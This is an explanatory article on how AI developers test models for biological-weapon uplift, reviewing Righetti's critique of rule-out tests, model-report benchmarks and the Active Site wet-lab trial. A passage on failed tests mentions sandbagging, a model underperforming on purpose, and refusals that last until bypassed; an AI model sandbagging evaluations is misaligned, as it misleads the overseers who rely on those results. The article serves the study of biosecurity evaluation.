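# Do AI labs' published biology tests track real-world risk? Luca Righetti's critique and the evidence

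## What the labs' biology tests are for, and Righetti's objection to them

A biology evaluation tests whether an AI model has biological abilities that someone could misuse, above all the ability to help a person make a biological weapon. Several leading AI developers run these evaluations on their major new models and publish some of the results in a model report, a document released with the model (also called a system card or model card). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company's safety policy calls for stronger safeguards. They use biology evaluations to judge whether a model has reached one.

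Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that has reached the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches that threshold when it gives "novice" actors enough additional help to create a known threat. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary that reproduces the definition, a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and the help is measured against the tools available in 2021. Researchers who run trials usually use "novice" more loosely, for a person with little or no laboratory experience. Ho and Berg (2025) point out in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that Anthropic and Google DeepMind set similar thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI also have a higher threshold, for models that would meaningfully help well-resourced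 experts.

These policies keep changing. In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in version 3.3 of its policy. By August, OpenAI was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The tests have also begun to matter legally. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document that matches its risk assessment and model reporting, including for biological risks, to new rules in California and the European Union.

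### The kinds of evidence

Much of what developers publish comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, usually graded automatically, that a company can rerun on each new model. For instance, ProtocolQA, from the research organisation FutureHouse, has multiple-choice questions about what has gone wrong in a laboratory procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio, has harder troubleshooting questions about work with viruses. A raw score on either means little without an expert baseline, the score that human specialists get on the same test. Ho and Berg report that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on virology test questions in their own sub-fields, so a model that scores 40% is doing very well. Benchmarks can also become saturated, which means that models score so high that the results no longer tell them apart or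 rule anything out.

In expert red-teaming, specialists question a model at length, try to get dangerous help from it, and judge its answers. This is more open-ended than a benchmark and harder to repeat consistently on the next model.

Neither method measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with AI than with ordinary tools such as internet search. To measure it, a developer has to run a trial with human participants. In a text-based uplift trial, participants write plans or answers, which graders mark. In a wet-lab trial, they work with biological materials in a laboratory. The strongest design is a randomized controlled trial (RCT), which assigns people to groups at random so that a difference in results can be attributed to the AI. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the largest public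 wet-lab RCT, with 153 participants.

Wet-lab trials are slow and expensive, but they are worth running because they can test tacit knowledge, which is practical know-how that is hard to write down. Some of it is "somatic", meaning hand skill that people learn by doing, and a written exam can hardly test that. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) collected the views of experts, who named tacit knowledge and the natural variability of biological data among the reasons uplift is hard to quantify at all.

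### Righetti and his writings

Luca Righetti studied economics at Cambridge, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and briefly advised the UK government's Office for AI. He then joined the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in December 2021 and was still there in 2024, when he published the two posts that set out his criticism. He is now a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), where he leads a team on national security risks from advanced AI, according to GovAI's *Luca Righetti* page. On the *Luca Righetti* page of MATS, a research mentoring programme, he says he also works with METR, which evaluates frontier models, on making system cards and evaluations more rigorous.

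Righetti made the general argument in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, published on the blog Planned Obsolescence in August 2024. That autumn he applied it to OpenAI's published tests of its o1-preview model. His later work mostly tries to supply what the posts found missing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), on which he is the corresponding author, sets out a standard for what a model report should disclose about its benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three companies' reports with that standard. He also worked on a forecasting study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), and was the sole author of *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a long report on turning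 test results into estimates of risk. He is a senior author of the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, who wrote the 2025 Epoch AI essay on the labs' biology evaluations, thank him for feedback.

### The argument of 2024

Writing in Planned Obsolescence, Righetti starts from the premise that any test an AI company is likely to use to find out whether its latest model is dangerous will be easier than the real task. A quiz omits laboratory work, and even a laboratory exercise omits getting hold of materials, avoiding the police and carrying out an attack.

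Righetti therefore sees a reason to trust a failing result. If any model that could coach a novice through making a weapon could also pass the test, then a model that fails the test cannot coach the novice. This is called a rule-out test. A developer that releases a model because it failed such a test is making what safety researchers call an inability argument, which holds that the model is safe because it cannot cause the harm.

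Passing a test doesn't show that a model can do the real task, because the model may have the skill the test measures but lack others the task requires. Righetti calls this a "weird one-directionality". It would be tolerable if developers had plenty of time, because someone would write a harder test each time models passed an easy one.

Righetti doubts they have the time. The UK's AI Safety Institute had seen models' scores rise from about 5% to 60% on a set of 101 microbiology questions between 2021 and 2023. Righetti wrote that if progress continued at that rate, models might match experts on every dangerous-capability test built by then as soon as 2025 or 2026. Even then, he wrote, many decision-makers would find the evidence too weak to justify costly measures such as securing a model's weights (the files that make up the trained model) or pausing development, so a dangerous model could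 arrive before there was a test that could convince them.

Righetti was about right on the scores. Hong and colleagues, writing in early 2026, say frontier models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting. New tests also keep appearing. The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) includes an open-ended version of ProtocolQA and newer tests, such as one on predicting protein function. In *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, Turner (2026) identified several tests he had not seen before, including a simulated laboratory workflow that the model tries to carry out on its own. This looks much like the upward ratchet Righetti described, though OpenAI labels the newest tests exploratory.

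How much this matters depends on the standard of proof. Righetti sets it high because the measures he has in mind would burden the company and deprive other people of the model's benefits. He quotes the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A company can choose a lower standard for itself, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it turned on its "ASL-3" protections for Claude Opus 4. It had not shown that the model had reached the threshold for those protections, but it could no longer clearly rule that out. Under a rule like that, a model that passes a test can trigger safeguards because the company can no longer use the test to rule out danger, and most of Righetti's objection no longer applies. But companies will accept such a rule only for safeguards that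 aren't too burdensome. They are unlikely to pause development for months because a multiple-choice test can no longer rule out danger, so Righetti's objection still applies to the most burdensome measures.

Developers could also stop relying on the claim that a model is unable to give dangerous help. Researchers interviewed for Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* expected that developers would have to argue instead that their safeguards can contain a capable model. Developers would then need to test the safeguards, but how strong the safeguards need to be would still depend on how much help the model could give.

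Righetti proposes working backwards from a test that would change minds, and agreeing in advance on what result would justify action. His hypothetical "gold standard" is a large trial of non-experts.

### What a sceptic can say about each test

Most of the post is a climb through tests of increasing difficulty, with an objection waiting at each step.

Righetti's argument begins with tests of knowledge. By 2024 models scored in the top 1% of Biology Olympiad entrants, but sceptics replied that they were only repeating what anyone could look up. The UK's AI Safety Institute therefore had experts write "Google-proof" questions. Models did about as well as biology PhD students who had an hour for each question and could search the web. This answers the sceptics' objection, but recalling facts is still a small part of laboratory work. A biologist has to plan a procedure step by step and adapt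 it to a particular laboratory, and often needs several attempts. Righetti quotes the molecular biologist Erika DeBenedictis, who compares this to baking meringues in an unfamiliar kitchen.

So the next test is troubleshooting. FutureHouse gave models laboratory protocols with a description of what had gone wrong and asked for the cause. In 2024 the models scored well below PhD level. In Righetti's story, this result reassures the head of the company, who releases the model. Righetti then supposes that next year's model passes. The sceptic can now object that the people who wrote the questions already knew what to ask. A layperson may not notice a problem, may describe it badly, or may be unable to carry out good advice. Someone who has never used a pipette can mismeasure tiny volumes or contaminate the tip, and skills like pipetting often take months to learn beside experienced scientists.

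Some readers thought this objection was weaker than it looks. One commenter on the Planned Obsolescence post, who had learned to pipette as a high-school intern, called hands-on skill "a very thin line of defense". The commenter argued that plenty of people have spent a month in a laboratory and that some of them would teach the basics for money, perhaps believing they were running a job-training class. Ho and Berg also suspect that sceptics overstate the importance of physical skill, since expert virologists do not seem to rank it far above other obstacles. If they are right, a pass on a good troubleshooting test is more worrying than Righetti thinks. More written questions will not settle the disagreement, because it is about how people acquire physical skill.

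In the hardest test Righetti describes, an AI model coaches novices in a real laboratory, and researchers compare their performance with that of novices who have only the internet. OpenAI had announced plans for what seemed to be a study of this sort. Even if AI clearly helped, Righetti thinks a sceptic could still credibly object. The organism might have been too easy to make, since a virus that causes a mild cold is far simpler to produce than smallpox. The laboratory might have been much better equipped than the garage or similar space where most terrorists would have to improvise. And the biology might be only one of several barriers, along with acquiring materials and planning an attack.

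A commenter raised a different difficulty by asking what would follow if both groups succeeded at high rates. Righetti answered that this would be bad, but AI would not be making the difference, so adding safeguards to models would probably not be the way to reduce the risk. An uplift trial measures what AI adds, so it can show zero uplift even when the danger is already high.

### When a failure is not reassuring

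The post's main text doesn't give enough support for the claim that a model's failure on a test suggests it is safe. The claim holds only if the testers drew out the model's best performance through prompting, tools and training, a process called elicitation. When elicitation is poor, a failed test reflects the testers' methods more than the model's abilities.

Righetti's own example comes from cybersecurity. Google's Project Zero, a security research team, found that scores on one kind of software-flaw test rose from 2% to 71% when it moved from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 Turbo with a set of tools called Naptime. That comparison mixes a stronger model with better tools, but Righetti has also given figures that show the effect of tools without changing the model. Several months after OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, specialised debugging tools raised its scores from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending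 on the task. A tester who had tried it without those tools on launch day would have recorded a clear failure and drawn the wrong conclusion. Biology may differ, because a cell culture doesn't give a model instant feedback as a debugger does. Still, a failure on release day is evidence about what a model can do with the tools available that day, and people keep using models and building tools for them long afterwards.

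The reassuring result in Righetti's story has the same weakness. In a footnote, he repeats FutureHouse's warning that its human experts could use tools on the troubleshooting questions and the models could not. He adds that models might do much better with web search or further training on similar questions. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and found that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as sampling many answers and keeping the best one, or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company judged the risk of substantial under-elicitation to be low and said it would track such gaps from then on.

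Safeguards can also lower a score. If a company tests a model already trained to refuse dangerous questions, a low score may reflect refusals, which last only until someone finds a way around them. McCaslin and colleagues note that readers of a model report often cannot tell whether a poor result comes from the model's limits, weak elicitation or safeguards that nobody tried hard enough to break. STREAM therefore includes questions about which safeguards were active during testing and how the testers elicited the answers.

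A model might even do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In the description of their MATS mentoring stream on AI misuse (*Luca Righetti, Seth Donoughe*), Righetti and Donoughe ask for applicants who can help demonstrate sandbagging and elicitation gaps, so they evidently don't think anyone has measured either well enough yet.

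## Reviews of the test results that labs publish

### OpenAI's o1-preview report

When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, it rated the model's biological risk "medium", up from "low" for GPT-4o. Under the company's policy at the time, a medium model could help experts reproduce a known threat, and a "high" model could help anyone with basic training do so. As under the later framework, a high model needed further safeguards before release, so the release depended on o1-preview being no higher than medium. OpenAI (2024) said the model met this condition because making a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace".

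Righetti looked for the evidence behind that claim. OpenAI was developing a wet-lab evaluation with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview without any results from that evaluation. Its evidence was three multiple-choice tests that stood in for laboratory help. Righetti asked whether each test is clearly easier than helping a novice and whether o1-preview clearly failed it. For the reasons he had given that August, a test supports OpenAI's claim only if both answers are yes.

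He thought ProtocolQA was fairly easy, so a clear failure would have been solid evidence. But the final version of o1-preview scored 81%. OpenAI gave no expert baseline, but FutureHouse had published a score of about 79% for human experts using Google. OpenAI used 108 questions, so chance alone could move the model's score by about seven points either way, which makes the two results indistinguishable. It was also unclear whether the model had internet access, as the experts did.

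OpenAI created its test of tacit knowledge with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that had worked with dangerous pathogens. The questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Righetti quoted a score of 69.1% for o1-preview and 66.7% for GPT-4o, but the 69.1% came from a research version without the final safety training. The version closer to release scored 66.7%, the same as GPT-4o. OpenAI said it aimed to find out whether models can "answer as well as experts", but it published no expert score. Righetti suspected that experts might not do much better than 69%, because hard multiple-choice tests often contain bad questions. In MMLU, a popular general benchmark, 57% of the virology questions contained errors.

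Cloning Scenarios was the one test on which o1-preview clearly scored below experts. It describes multi-step experiments that copy and combine pieces of DNA and asks what the end product is. Experts with specialised software got 60%, while o1-preview got 39.4% (13 of the 33 questions), about halfway between the experts and random guessing. Righetti questioned whether this test is easier than the real task. FutureHouse wrote it to see whether models could help professional biologists with new research, and the questions are tricky enough that a model might fail them and still be useful to a novice.

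The model also had to answer in one go and without the software. The US AI Safety Institute gave software to o1-preview and other models in a pilot study and found no clear effect on this test, so it might not have helped much. Righetti had stronger evidence that a person and a model together might outscore the model alone. On an earlier set of long-form biology questions, OpenAI had found that novices scored 20–30% with the internet and 50–70% with GPT-4o, although GPT-4o by itself apparently scored close to zero. He combined these figures from several documents, and OpenAI may have changed the questions or the grading between them.

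o1-preview did well on the test that was clearly easy enough, fell short on one that may have been too hard, and got a score on the third that nobody could interpret. Righetti concluded that he could not tell whether the model met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and he doubted that OpenAI could. He did not claim that the model was dangerous. He also credited OpenAI with publishing enough for him to check, which other companies mostly had not done. He disclosed that Open Philanthropy, his employer at the time, had funded both ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios. Any bias from this should have made him trust the tests more than he did.

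Some of OpenAI's other results also cast doubt on its claim. The company asked biology experts to compare some of the best answers written by human experts with answers from a version of o1-preview that lacked the extra safety training. 74% of the time, the reviewers judged that the model's procedure would be easier to carry out in a laboratory. This is a reason to think models may help somewhat with hands-on skill, although the reviewers were judging written procedures, not laboratory results.

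The developer of BioLP-bench, another troubleshooting test, told Righetti about a more basic problem, which is that models score very differently on BioLP-bench and ProtocolQA even though the two are supposed to measure much the same thing. GPT-4o scored 53% on ProtocolQA and 17% on BioLP-bench, while an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48% and 7%. Righetti replied that the scores look more consistent when compared with expert baselines, since BioLP-bench may be harder. Greater difficulty would explain why both models scored lower on BioLP-bench, but not why GPT-4o scored more than twice as high as Claude on it when their ProtocolQA scores were close.

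OpenAI added expert baselines that December, in its model report for the full o1. It rewrote the ProtocolQA questions to require short written answers and gave them to 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus scored 57%. Every model scored below both, which is the closest either report comes to a failed rule-out test. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model beat the median expert's 57%, but none beat the consensus score of 80%, so Righetti's suspicion was right about the typical expert. OpenAI no longer listed Cloning Scenarios among its main tests. The report's biology section does not mention Righetti, and OpenAI may have planned the changes anyway.

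OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound on what the model could do, but it kept the medium rating and repeated its sentence about hands-on skills. It has since stopped making that argument for its strongest models. OpenAI's 2026 model report, *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, treats both that model and GPT-5.5 as "High" in biology and chemistry.

### Eight companies in June 2025

Ho and Berg asked a similar question about the whole industry three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. They reviewed eight companies' model reports and sorted the biology evaluations in the latest ones by type. They counted a model as tested only if the company gave at least a line or two about its methods and results.

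By Ho and Berg's count, benchmarks made up four of Anthropic's ten biology evaluations (40%), two of OpenAI's four (50%) and four of Google DeepMind's five (80%). They counted only closed-ended questions with automatic grading as benchmarks, and a looser definition would raise the shares.

Four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published nothing about biology results. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama 4 models but gave almost no detail beyond mentioning red-teaming. xAI left this group two months later when it published the *Grok 4 model card* (2025), which covers dual-use capabilities (those with both beneficial and harmful uses).

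Models were hard to compare even among the companies that did publish. For instance, OpenAI's o4-mini was broadly as capable as Claude Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how it would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. Ho and Berg were inclined to trust outside testers more, since a company that finds a dangerous ability creates extra work and delay for itself. In 2025 outside testing was infrequent, and testers often could not access a model before its release. At least some outside testing now happens, including SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, a 2026 study of an OpenAI model. SecureBio took OpenAI's advice on elicitation but kept control of the methods, and it compared the model's scores with those of PhD-level experts.

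### The three common benchmarks

Three benchmarks turned up most often in the model reports, and a high score means something different on each.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is the test furthest from laboratory work. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presented 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Li and colleagues chose knowledge close to dangerous knowledge and filtered out anything sensitive. They wanted a public measure of hazardous knowledge and a target for "unlearning", which means removing such knowledge from a trained model. Ho and Berg thought many of the questions read like a science quiz. Li and colleagues were also modest about the benchmark. Months before Righetti's first post, they made his point that a low score is better evidence than a high one.

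LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice tests of whether a model would be a useful biology research assistant. ProtocolQA and Cloning Scenarios are parts of it, and companies also use its questions about DNA and protein sequences (SeqQA) and scientific figures (FigQA). LAB-Bench is closer to practical work than WMDP, but FutureHouse did not design it to measure dangerous abilities. ProtocolQA's designers inserted errors into published protocols, and Ho and Berg objected that it is unclear how closely these resemble the mistakes people really make. An attacker could also just look up the correct protocol.

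Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) was substantially more informative than either. Its troubleshooting questions often include images, and its writers tried to choose practical problems that nobody could solve by searching the web. Many of the questions depend on tacit knowledge that would matter for making an animal virus. OpenAI's o3 had the highest score at the time, 43.8%, which was about twice the average for expert virologists. Ho and Berg thought results like this were some real evidence that models could help amateurs, though they were wary of inferring uplift from any written test.

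Two publications from 2026 are similarly cautious. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, describes the same gap between o3 and the experts as informative but says it needs careful interpretation. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developers of a model that scores near the top on VCT's text-only questions, says the test measures virology knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability".

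VCT scores also depend on how a company runs the test. SecureBio recommends a format in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. OpenAI used an easier version with a single right answer, on which o1 and o3 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. Reed and colleagues point out that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in SecureBio's own tests with the harder format, so the easier version may have reached its ceiling.

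Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could not see how it compared with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added human scores from other publications, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest. The comparison on VCT favors the model, because the experts had taken the harder format.

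Ho and Berg found that on most public biology benchmarks, models went from mostly below experts in early 2023 to clearly above them two years later. LAB-Bench and WMDP were largely saturated, and VCT was the exception. Anthropic called VCT saturated too, because even its older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten the expert average. Ho and Berg thought that was probably a mistake, since the best score was still under 50%. Both descriptions are reasonable. Scores on VCT could still distinguish better models from worse ones, but Anthropic was using it as a rule-out test with the expert average as the threshold, and it no longer worked for that purpose once models passed the threshold.

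Companies have kept using all three. xAI's 2026 *Grok 4.5 Model Card* has sections on VCT, WMDP, LAB-Bench and the open-ended ProtocolQA. Ho and Berg suggest two reasons for keeping saturated tests: running an existing test is easier than writing a new one, and the scores allow comparison between companies.

### A threshold of 125%

The evaluations other than public benchmarks could in principle be more informative about risk, but Ho and Berg found most of them impossible to interpret. Their main example is the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet, and other groups could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, which Anthropic reports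 as an uplift of 2.53 times. Anthropic considered an uplift of 2.8 times or less acceptable and 5 times or more a significant additional risk.

The threshold for significant risk is five times the control group's score of 25%, which is 125%. If 100% is full marks, a group that wrote perfect plans would show an uplift of only four times, so no model could reach the threshold. Anthropic gave an alternative threshold, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, but it has the same problem. If raw uplift is the assisted group's score minus the control group's, the assisted group would need 105%. Ho and Berg guessed that Anthropic divides this difference by the assisted group's score, which would make the two thresholds equivalent, because (125 − 25) / 125 = 0.8.

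The fivefold threshold would make sense if scores can go above 100%, or if Anthropic had expected the control group to score 20% or less. Anthropic's model report does not give the range of possible scores, though that detail seems unlikely to help an attacker. Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety claims, called the threshold absurd in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025).

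Anthropic's published threshold did not settle the matter. An uplift of 2.53 times is inside the range the company had called acceptable, but it decided that the result was too close to the threshold to rule out danger. That was sensible, given how few participants there were and the margin of 13 points either way on each average. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a table of seven developers, lists a human uplift trial only for Anthropic.

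### Anthropic's decision and the two-sided verdict

The rest of the evidence on Claude Opus 4 was mixed. Anthropic had the model carry out two long virology tasks as an agent. It treated a score below 50% as ruling out danger and a score above 80% as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It matched or beat human experts on three of the four LAB-Bench tests Anthropic used and fell well short of them on the fourth, FigQA. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold for concern of 27. Deloitte's red-teamers thought it substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it still made errors that would have stopped many people.

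Anthropic's policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. In *Activating ASL-3 protections*, Anthropic said it might relax these protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 did not need them. The protections include classifiers that block a narrow range of weapons-related answers and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model's weights.

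Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 without these protections, and its reasons are harder to follow. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the virology tasks, in the middle range where a model needs further evaluation under Anthropic's own rule. Stein-Perlman objected that the company never explained which results it had based its decision on.

Ho and Berg discuss two sceptical objections that the tests barely address. One is that making a weapon takes manual skill, but they suspect sceptics overstate its importance. They add that plenty of tacit knowledge isn't physical, so high scores on tests of the non-physical kind should worry even people who think tacit knowledge is the main barrier.

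The other objection, also from virologists, is that synthesising a virus takes a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without anyone noticing. Anthropic's planning trial may have touched on this, but planning to get a laboratory is very different from having one. Ho and Berg reply that many people already have access to suitable facilities, and that some threats may not require them. This reply is most convincing for people who already have access to a laboratory, and less so for an amateur starting from nothing with a chatbot's help. Ho and Berg think physical trials are probably needed to answer either objection, though they worry that requiring them for every model is too strict a standard.

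Peppin, Reuel and colleagues had been more sceptical in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). They found the published studies immature and often speculative, and saw no sign of immediate risk from the models of the day. They called for research on the whole chain of steps to an attack. The language models in the studies they reviewed were of the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation.

Ho and Berg believe the existing evaluations do not provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, largely because the evaluations are not very informative. They add that the results do make the risk plausible, and they conclude that Anthropic was "largely justified" in activating its ASL-3 protections because nobody could rule the risk out. The two conclusions are compatible because they require different standards of proof.

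Stein-Perlman also found OpenAI's case for safety unconvincing. The company had said its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known threats, and o3 had matched or beaten the expert baseline on three of its four published biology tests. OpenAI did not explain why o3 was still below the threshold. Within about three months, Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025) that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities.

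## Controlled trials and forecasts of how much AI helps novices

By mid-2025, AI models were beating expert virologists on written tests, but hardly anyone had checked whether a beginner could use that knowledge in a laboratory. That summer, Righetti and Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues reported in February 2026. Righetti, writing for METR (2026), described the question as whether a novice could use AI to do wet-lab tasks they could not otherwise do. The trial is close to the "gold standard" he had imagined in 2024.

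### The Active Site trial

The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory, where they worked alone on five tasks. Three "core" tasks (cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production) modeled the steps someone would take to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The trial used a harmless virus. Participants got a goal for each task and had to work out the method and materials themselves.

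The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, so classifiers blocking answers cannot explain a weak result. All participants, including the internet group, took a four-hour course on using AI before random assignment.

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome before the trial began and fixed their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group. The staff who judged the samples did not know the group assignments either. After the trial, but before unblinding, the researchers lowered the standard for success at virus production because limits on the supplies they had provided made the original standard unrealistic.

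The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did so. The table also shows the rates for each task, mostly using the rounded figures from Active Site's summary.

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
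| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| RNA quantification | 10% | 7% |

The test of whether the AI group did better on the main outcome gave a one-sided P value of 0.759. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a result at least this favorable to AI about three times in four.

### How much the null result rules out

Because so few people finished in either group, the trial could easily have missed a substantial effect, and its result does not prove that AI made no difference. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, and recruited enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. The tasks turned out to be much harder than their pilot tests had suggested.

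Given the internet group's actual completion rate of 6.6%, Hong and colleagues estimated that the trial's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) was about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 and 73% for an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio compares two groups' odds of success, meaning the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. Here, an odds ratio of 2 would mean that AI raised the completion rate to about 12%, and an odds ratio of 3 would mean a rise to about 17%.

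The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting the rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by about two and a half, but not with a fivefold increase. Active Site points out that one or two lucky participants can change a result like this. If two more people in the AI group had finished, that group's completion rate would have been 7.8%, higher than the other group's.

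Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. It estimates that people with AI were 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a "typical" task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. For the whole core sequence, the estimate is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Both intervals include 1, which would mean no effect, and the researchers added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. The estimates are reasonable best guesses, and the intervals make a very large effect unlikely.

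The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where the difference just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 62.5% of the internet group, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average, and with fewer attempts. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, so one result near the cut-off is weaker evidence than the same P value would be from a single test.

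People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they did not finish. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. A model that accounts for this gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. This could matter for someone who had more than eight weeks to work.

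### What held the participants back

Participants with AI sent it an average of 23 prompts a day but often got bad answers, especially about cloning, where the models frequently proposed the wrong DNA sequences and materials. These participants first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but took about as long to request the right ones. Their belief that AI was helping them fell between the second week and the eighth, while the internet group increasingly thought AI would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

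Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between these results and the benchmarks. The first is that beginners may not know what to ask or may not notice when an answer is wrong, an objection Righetti had expected from sceptics. The second is that the participants, like some testers, may have been poor at eliciting what the models could do. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. More practice might not have helped, though, since people who used AI more did no better at cell culture.

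The trial also tested physical skills. Half of the internet group passed the pipetting test within about three days, although some of them had probably used a pipette before. Righetti had given pipetting as an example of a skill that often takes months to learn. More than half also managed cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor. These results give some support to Ho and Berg's suspicion that sceptics overstate the importance of hand skill, at least for basic techniques. Most people failed at cloning and virus production with or without AI.

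It is unclear whether the trial was easier or harder than building a weapon. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. This made the trial easier, as a rule-out test should be. But participants also had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, limits a real attacker would not face. Hong and colleagues say their result may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, partly because models and people's skill at using them keep improving.

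The Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members are leading AI companies), Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation funded the trial. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorized publication. Funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. AI companies have an interest in a null result, but registration and blinded assessment made it hard for anyone to bias the trial towards one.

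Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had worked with OpenAI on a wet-lab evaluation in 2024, ran a much smaller pilot. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no wet-lab experience a standard three-day procedure using harmless bacteria. On the first attempt, three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 finished, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favor about a quarter of the time. Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. The most useful observations were about how people used the AI. Volunteers using an earlier version of ChatGPT repeatedly got instructions to press red buttons that did not exist. This did not happen with o1, but users said its long answers slowed them down.

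### A computer-based study with a large effect

Also in February 2026, researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and elsewhere published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), which seems to point the other way. In the study, 57 novices worked on biology problems at a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some could use several AI models, and the others had only the internet. The problems came from eight sets, including VCT and LAB-Bench.

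AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a large increase of about 3.4 times. The paper's abstract describes the novices as "4.16× more accurate" with AI, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* repeats the figure in that sense, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, as the label on its confidence interval (2.63 to 6.87) in the body of the paper shows. A 5% chance of success means odds of 1 to 19, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a chance of about 18%. If accuracy itself had risen 4.16 times, it would have reached about 21%.

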